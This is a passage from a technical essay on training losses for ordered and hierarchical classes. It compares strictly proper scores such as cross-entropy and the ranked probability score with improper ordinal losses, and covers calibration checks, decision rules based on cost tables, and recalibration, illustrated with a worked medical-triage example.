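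On this test, all four cross-entropy predictors did better than the three that accounted for order, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The kappa network did worst.

The two results are compatible because the second test depends only on how a predictor ranks its cases. For example, a model that always reports 60% can be perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

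The test result still depends partly on how often a model is wrong, even after scaling, although Haas and Hüllermeier describe the test as independent of predictive performance. Suppose an honest model reports 60% confidence on half its cases and 90% on the other half. It scores 0.40. A second model ranks the cases in the same way but is wrong on 60% of the uncertain half instead of 40%. It scores 0.55 because its extra errors are easy to flag. The cross-entropy network made slightly more errors than the RPS network, so this effect could explain part of its lead.

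Some of the uncertainty measures in the test also depend on how much the ten versions of a predictor disagree. A proper loss rewards each version for an honest report but does not affect how much the versions differ.

### Do ordinal losses favour a single peak?

Haas and Hüllermeier attribute the result to ordinal losses pushing a model towards narrow, single-peaked distributions, which hide the cases where a large error is possible. This explanation is right for the kappa loss. They illustrate the effect with networks trained on cross-entropy and on the kappa loss, and the kappa networks' distributions are visibly narrower.

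The explanation can't hold for the RPS at its optimum, because the optimal forecast keeps both peaks in the split case. If the RPS network lost the second peak, the cause must be limited training or the set-up.

Second peaks are also probably too rare to matter so much. Yamasaki used an unrestricted network trained on 800 examples to estimate how often the true distribution has a single peak in 21 standard datasets. With five classes, the share was at least 88% in every dataset, compared with 13% for distributions drawn at random. With ten classes, it ranged from 32% to 88%. For three collections of face photographs with 26 to 55 age classes, it was under 1%, but the estimated distributions were still close to having a single peak, and small bumps were enough to break the strict definition.

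These rates depend partly on the networks that produced them. For one of the ten-class datasets, the estimate was 68% in the 2025 study and 23% in Yamasaki's 2026 study. Sixteen of the 21 datasets also come from cutting a continuous number into bins, which makes a single peak likely. Human ratings can have more than one peak. Haas (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Prescriptive Analytics for Automating Expert Ratings*, studied a car maker's experts, who decide what share of a repair bill to cover after the warranty expires. They choose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but they overuse the extremes and round towards the midpoint, so a model of their decisions needs to be able to report several peaks.

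Another possible explanation for the RPS network's better calibration is that its gradients shrink faster as it becomes certain of the correct grade. With two grades, if the network gives the correct one probability $P$, the gradient for its score has size $1-P$ under cross-entropy and $2P(1-P)^2$ under the RPS. At $P = 0.99$ these are 0.01 and 0.0002, so cross-entropy pushes the report towards full certainty about 50 times as hard, which encourages overfitting.

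The same weakness slows the correction of an understated risk. If the true risk of severe disease is 10% and the network reports 2%, the average gradient back towards 10% is 0.08 under cross-entropy and 0.003 under the RPS. If training stops early, the network may therefore leave small, distant risks too low, and those risks distinguish a dangerous case from a safe one. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales the steps as a whole but doesn't restore the balance between examples. This explanation is only a guess, though it would explain both results without any preference for a single peak.

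The set-up could also be responsible. Haas and Hüllermeier deliberately didn't tune the networks and used a single learning rate, 0.001, with at most 200 passes through the data. A setting that suits cross-entropy may be poor for a loss with much smaller gradients. The cross-entropy network came from the software library scikit-learn, whose neural network classifier offers no other loss, so the ordinal networks needed separate code. If that code used a different stopping rule, the effect of the rule would be mixed up with the effect of the loss.

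A fairer comparison would run all the losses through the same code and tune each one on held-out data. Repeating it with increasingly large training sets would show whether the cross-entropy network keeps its lead. If the lead shrinks, limited data was the cause. If it doesn't, the optimiser may be the cause, and training the RPS network for much longer would test that. Scoring single networks alongside the averages of ten would also help.

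### Why focal loss can improve calibration

A well-known objection to relying on properness comes from focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 for detecting objects in images. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident of the correct answer:

$$\ell(p,k) = -(1-p_k)^\gamma \log p_k.$$

Focal loss is improper. With $\gamma = 2$, the optimal report for the patient with true distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is about (0.49, 0.35, 0.16). With two classes, a network minimizes the loss by reporting 69% for an answer that is right 90% of the time. Yet Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers trained with focal loss were often much better calibrated than ones trained with cross-entropy.

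In 2024, Viacheslav Komisarenko and Meelis Kull showed that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a step that raises the network's confidence. The network's own output is therefore less confident than the output that training with the proper loss alone would have produced. They also related the step to temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data.

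The match is close for two classes and looser for three or more. With two classes and $\gamma = 2$, the logarithm of the reported odds is the logarithm of the true odds divided by about 2.7, for any true probability from 63% to 99.7%. Suppose overfitting would lead a network to report 99.7% for answers that are right 90% of the time. Focal loss lowers the report to 90%, so the two errors cancel. If a network hasn't overfitted, focal loss still lowers its reports, which makes them too low.

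Focal loss fixes how much to soften the predicted probabilities before anyone knows how much the network will overfit, whereas temperature scaling estimates the amount after training. A low calibration error on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that focal loss works in general, since the underconfidence it encourages may just happen to offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

This argument is weaker for distance-aware losses. Softening treats all classes alike, but ordinal log loss can reduce the reported probability of severe disease to zero for the patient whose risk is 10%, and temperature scaling cannot restore it.

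### Measurements that expose a distorted report

The simplest check is to compute strictly proper scores on held-out cases. Using at least two is worthwhile because they are sensitive to different faults. For example, if every test patient were like the one whose report moved from an honest (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.38, 0.02), it would take about 225 patients for the difference in average RPS between the two reports to exceed twice its standard error. With cross-entropy, it would take about 130.

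A score can improve because the probabilities are more honest or because they carry more information about each case. Every proper score separates into a calibration part and a sharpness part, and Gruber (2025) extends this decomposition beyond classification in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification*. The condition in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* suggests a practical way to estimate the calibration part. A developer fits a simple correction to the reported probabilities on half of the held-out cases and applies it to the other half. If the score improves noticeably, the original probabilities were miscalibrated, and the size of the improvement shows roughly by how much.

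For ordered grades, checking calibration at each boundary reveals more than checking it for the top class. The developer adds up the reported probabilities above a boundary and compares the total with the number of cases that were actually above it. The patient's altered report passes the top-class check, but at the last boundary it predicts 2 severe cases per 100 patients when about 10 occur. Around 60 patients are enough to detect this discrepancy, far fewer than either score requires.

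Rossellini and colleagues supply a suitable measure for each boundary, the cutoff calibration error. They show that the standard calibration error is impossible to estimate reliably when reports can take any value, because almost every value occurs only once. The cutoff calibration error uses ranges of reported probability instead. For each range, it takes the difference between the expected and actual number of events and divides it by the total number of cases. The error is the largest of these results over all possible ranges.

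Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a reported risk of severe disease below 5%, averaging 2%. The reports predict 6 severe cases, and 30 occur. This range has an error of 24/1,000, or 0.024. If no other range is worse, a doctor who orders a test above some fixed risk loses at most twice that, 0.048, by using the reports as they stand instead of the best correction that keeps their order. (The loss counts a missed case as $1-\tau$ and a needless test as $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the doctor's threshold.)

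Measures that give little weight to small errors in the probabilities can't offer such a guarantee. In one of Rossellini and colleagues' examples, a model reports 74.9% whenever an event is certain to happen and 75.1% whenever it is certain not to. Every report is within a tenth of a percentage point of a calibrated 75%, but anyone who acts only on reports above 75% will act only when the event won't happen.

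Looking at the worst-scored cases individually also helps. Galdran sorted the predictions of a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The worst prediction by the RPS gave a healthy eye a high probability of the most advanced disease. The worst by cross-entropy placed a healthy eye one grade too high. Such a list can reveal faults that an average hides, though a single bad score may be due to chance.

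None of these checks can reveal the true distribution for one patient, so a developer who needs a known distribution has to choose one and generate labels from it. One way is to create two recognisable groups of cases, draw one group's labels from the split distribution and the other's from the flat one, and train the network as usual. Under cross-entropy or the RPS, the average probability of "moderate" should be near 0% in the first group and near 33% in the second. Under ordinal log loss with squared distances, it should be near 60% and 67%. If a network trained on a proper loss misses its targets, the developer can repeat the run with ten times as many labels. Any error that remains suggests a problem with the network or the optimiser.

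## Keeping honest probabilities and still counting distance

Any system that acts on reported probabilities has to turn them into an answer, and a developer can account for distance at that step instead of in the loss. This keeps the incentive for honesty and needs no retraining, so it is the first option to try.

### Choosing the answer after training

The developer trains with cross-entropy or another strictly proper loss and puts the penalties in a separate table $C$, where $C_{ak}$ is the cost of action $a$ when the correct class is $k$. For each case, the system takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

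$$\arg\min_a \sum_k p_k\,C_{ak}.$$

The actions don't have to match the classes. In this example, a triage system can send a patient home, book a clinic visit or admit the patient at once. The last column is for the patient with true distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Action | Cost if mild | Cost if moderate | Cost if severe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 40 | 5.2 |
| Clinic visit | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.4 |
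| Admit now | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 |

The clinic visit has a much lower expected loss than sending the patient home, mostly because of the 10% risk of severe disease. This is true even though "mild" is the most likely grade and sending the patient home is the best action for a mild case.

Now suppose the clinic fills up and the longer wait raises the penalty for sending a severe case there from 8 to 30. The expected penalty for a clinic visit rises to 3.6, so admission now has the lowest expected penalty. The developer changes one number in the table without changing the network. If the network had learned the optimal report under ordinal log loss, (0.58, 0.42, 0), the system would keep sending this patient to the clinic, because the new number has no effect when "severe" gets zero probability.

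Separating the report from the answer also removes the incentive to misreport under the hierarchical error distance. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.3 for "tabby", 0.3 for "tiger cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the rule picks "tabby" from the honest report, for an expected distance of 1.1. Previously, achieving that distance required a misreport.

The rule needs honest probabilities. If an overfitted network reports (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) for the triage patient, then at the original costs, sending the patient home appears to have an expected cost of 0.56 and the clinic visit 1.03, so the system sends the patient home. A developer should therefore check calibration, and correct it if necessary, before applying the rule.

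### What the rule gains in practice

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to image classifiers in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, using hierarchical error distance as the penalty for a mistake. They trained the same network design with cross-entropy and with several hierarchy-aware methods, including the soft labels and hierarchical cross-entropy of Bertinetto and colleagues.

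For the top answer, the rule lowered average cost only marginally, but no hierarchy-aware method significantly beat plain cross-entropy either. The rule helped much more with ranked lists. When Karthik and colleagues sorted the classes by expected cost, the top 5 and top 20 were much closer to the correct class than under any other method, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A theorem in the paper explains why the top answer rarely changes. If one class has more than half the probability, it also has the lowest expected penalty, for any tree and any other distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Switching from class $i$ to class $j$ adds $d_{ij}$ to the penalty when $i$ is correct and reduces it by at most $d_{ij}$ when it isn't, so switching can't lower the expected penalty if $i$ is correct more than half the time. The triage penalties don't obey the inequality, which is why a patient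 with a 60% chance of mild disease still goes to the clinic. Squared distances don't obey it either. The decision rule therefore matters most when penalties grow steeply.

Karthik and colleagues also found that some earlier gains from hierarchy-aware training came from the way researchers measured them. A common measure averages severity over only the examples a model gets wrong. If a model makes 100 mistakes with an average severity of 3, and then makes 100 more with a severity of 1, its average falls to 2, which counts as an improvement even though the model has only got worse. The soft-label and hierarchical networks that looked best on this measure had mostly added mild mistakes.

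The table shows the expected calibration error of some of these networks before and after temperature scaling. A smaller $\beta$ spreads the soft labels out more, and a larger $\alpha$ gives less weight to choices low in the tree.

| Training loss | tieredImageNet-H | After scaling | iNaturalist-H | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.4 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
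| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.6 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Soft labels, β = 15 | 7.1% | 4.8% | 34.6% | 16.6% |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 57.2% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 11.5% |

Large errors are expected from soft labels, because the report that minimizes their loss is too spread out. Dividing the logits by a single number can't undo a distortion that depends on the distances between classes. Hierarchical cross-entropy is strictly proper and did far better, although its calibration was worse at the larger $\alpha$.

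A system that may answer with a broad category can avoid some mistakes by being less specific. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) derives the best answer for several hierarchical measures. When error is measured as the number of steps through the tree, the best answer is the most specific category with a probability above one half. In the cat and dog example this is "cat", with an expected distance of 1.4 steps from the true label, compared with 1.8 for "tabby" or "dog".

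Across classifiers trained with various losses, the best rule for each measure typically beat the average of the other rules by 1% to 5%, and by 10% on one measure of severity. The gains were modest because most predictions were confident, and every sensible rule gives the same answer when the model is nearly certain. The gains grew when Plaud and colleagues blurred the images. For a heavily blurred image of a golden retriever, the most probable class was wrong, while one of their rules gave the correct but less specific answer "hunting dog".

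The same idea works for numbers from language models. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts a review's star rating, with probability 0.3 for one star, 0.3 for three and 0.4 for five. The most probable rating is five, but the median, three, has a lower expected absolute error (1.4 against 1.8). The mean, 3.2, minimizes the expected squared error.

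Lukasik and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from PaLM-2 models without any further training. On Amazon reviews, answering with the median reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. On rating the similarity of two sentences, answering with the mean reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. They sharpened the models' probabilities to get these results, a step they say may be unnecessary when the probabilities are accurate.

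### Adding distance to a strictly proper loss

If the mistakes are still too serious, the developer can train with a distance-aware loss that is strictly proper. The RPS suits ordered grades, and hierarchical cross-entropy or the Resistance score of Hilfiker and colleagues suits classes in a tree. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, these losses have the same optimum as cross-entropy, so they can help only when limited data or an insufficiently flexible network keeps the model from reaching it.

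In that situation, the loss affects which errors remain. Suppose the true distribution is flat and a limited network overstates "mild" by 10 percentage points. Those points can come from "moderate" or from "severe". Cross-entropy and the Brier score penalise both errors equally, while the RPS penalises the error twice as much if the points come from "severe" (0.02 against 0.01). If errors become much more serious at one boundary, as they do between moderate and severe in the triage example, the developer can give that boundary more weight, which gives a limited network a stronger incentive to be accurate there.

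*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) lets us compare the gain from the loss with the gain from the decision rule. It trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write an assessment of a text and then score the text from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores, averaged over four test sets.

| Training loss | Answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
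| Cross-entropy | written score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | mean of the score distribution | 0.617 |
| Cross-entropy plus squared error of the mean | mean of the score distribution | 0.650 |

About three quarters of the total gain came from changing the answer alone. The combined loss in the last row is strictly proper for the score, given the written assessment, for the same reason as the squared-error form of the number token loss. (The first row understates what ordinary training can do. A version trained on assessments written by GPT-4 reached 0.557 with cross-entropy and a written score.)

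The case for training on the RPS is strongest for small datasets. On Haas and Hüllermeier's 23 small datasets, the network trained on the RPS was much better calibrated than the one trained on cross-entropy, although it was worse at detecting its own errors. The main drawback is that the RPS gives a model only a weak incentive to report small risks. Adding cross-entropy to the loss strengthens that incentive.

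To choose between the first two options, the developer can train both networks, correct any miscalibration and use each network's probabilities to pick the action with the lowest expected loss on held-out cases. The comparison should include the average loss from those actions and a strictly proper score. Comparing only the most probable classes, as Kasa and colleagues did, would be unfair to the cross-entropy network.

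### Undoing a known distortion

If a developer can't retrain, or an improper loss has given clearly better results on limited data, the developer can still recover probabilities by inverting the formula that maps each true distribution to its optimal report. This requires each true distribution to have its own optimal report. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) proves that the corrected probabilities are calibrated if and only if the network's reports match the optimal reports for the frequencies that actually occur, so inversion works only if training has come close enough to the loss's optimum.

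In the earlier example, giving severe cases five times the weight turned a true risk of 10% into a report of 36%. If training stops early and the network reports only 20%, inverting the formula gives 4.8%, less than half the true risk.

Inverting soft labels can produce negative probabilities. With the smoothing matrix used earlier, the optimal report always gives "moderate" at least 20%. If a network reports (0.85, 0.14, 0.01), inversion gives "moderate" a probability of −10%. The negative value means the network has missed its optimum, and setting it to zero doesn't make the other probabilities trustworthy.

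The alternative is to recalibrate on held-out data by replacing each report with the frequencies observed among cases that received similar reports. This needs no formula and also corrects errors from overfitting or stopping early. In the example above, it would map 20% to about 10%. But it needs enough labels. With 100 similar cases and a true risk of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of three percentage points. Recalibrating a whole distribution takes far more data than recalibrating one probability, because fewer cases have similar reports.

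For a yes-or-no decision, moving the threshold can work as well as recalibration. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does if the true frequency never falls as the reported probability rises. For example, the loss that raised boundary errors to the third power turned a true risk of 10% into a report of 25%. A doctor who wants to act on risks above 10% can act on reports above 25% instead.

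### What recalibration can't restore

Recalibration gives the same correction to every case with the same report. If an improper loss has made a model give the same report for two different beliefs, recalibration can only replace that report with the average of those beliefs.

Suppose a network fully minimizes the earth mover's distance to one-hot labels. Patient A is the triage patient, with true distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and patient B has (0.98, 0.02, 0). The median grade is "mild" for both, so the network reports (1, 0, 0) for both. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, recalibration changes both reports to (0.79, 0.16, 0.05). The new reports are perfectly calibrated, but they halve A's risk of severe disease and give B a 5% risk of it when B has none.

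The table applies the original triage costs.

| Report | Action for A | Action for B | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | home | home | 2.64 |
| Recalibrated | clinic | clinic | 1.19 |
| Honest | clinic | home | 0.74 |

Recalibration removes most of the excess cost. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no other rule based only on a network's reports can do better for yes-or-no decisions, and the same argument works with three actions. They call the variation in true risk among cases with the same report the "grouping loss". To reduce its cost (0.45 here), the developer has to use the scans again, either through further training or by calibrating separately within recognisable groups of patients. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show how to estimate from data whether the remaining cost is large enough to justify this.

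A real network usually doesn't reach complete certainty, so its reports for A and B may still differ slightly. Recalibration can use this difference if it is consistent, but a developer can't rely on it because further training on the same loss tends to remove it.

### When only one answer is ever used

Some systems only need a single answer. For example, a website might display a predicted star rating, and nobody sets thresholds, passes on uncertain cases or changes the costs later. An improper loss is then a reasonable choice if its optimal report leads to the right answer. A loss that is proper but not strictly proper is also reasonable.

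Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue for training directly on the answer in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*. They prove that a small error in the probabilities, as measured by cross-entropy, can cause a large error in the mean. Suppose the correct number is certainly 0, and the model puts 99% on 0 and 1% on 1,000. The extra cross-entropy is only 0.01, but the mean is off by 10.

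The method trains a language model on the squared error of its mean prediction. The table gives root mean squared errors for Gemma-2 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters.

| Task and model | Cross-entropy, written number | Cross-entropy, mean | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless product reviews, 2B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Wireless product reviews, 9B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
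| Music reviews, 9B | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sentence similarity, 9B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

On the reviews, the large gap between the last two columns suggests that the probabilities from the models trained on cross-entropy were far from honest. In the second row, answering with the mean did worse than answering with the written number, which can't happen on average when the probabilities are honest. Recalibrating first might have narrowed the gap.

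The price is that only the mean of the distribution remains meaningful, because this loss is proper but not strictly proper.

In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) attach a small module to a language model. The module reads the model's internal representations and outputs one number instead of a distribution. Across six datasets and four language models, its root mean squared error was about 20% lower than that of the method by Lukasik and colleagues. It is also faster than computing a mean, which requires sampling several answers or scoring every candidate. The module outputs no probabilities, so users can't mistake its output for honest ones.

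For ordered grades, the relevant guarantee is Fisher consistency. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, call a training loss consistent with a measure of error if every model that minimises the expected loss also has the lowest possible expected error. They prove that several common losses are consistent with absolute error. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, consistency guarantees good decisions but not honest probabilities.

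Two of the losses they study, the hinge loss and the logistic loss, give each boundary between grades a score, which is positive if the case probably falls at or below that boundary. With the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, the optimal scores are +1 and +1 for both patient A and patient B. Both correctly get the grade "mild", but the scores don't show that A is at much greater risk. With the logistic loss, the optimal score is the logarithm of the odds at each boundary. For A the scores are 0.41 and 2.20, which convert back to cumulative probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Both losses lead to the same grade, so a developer who might ever need the probabilities should choose the logistic one.
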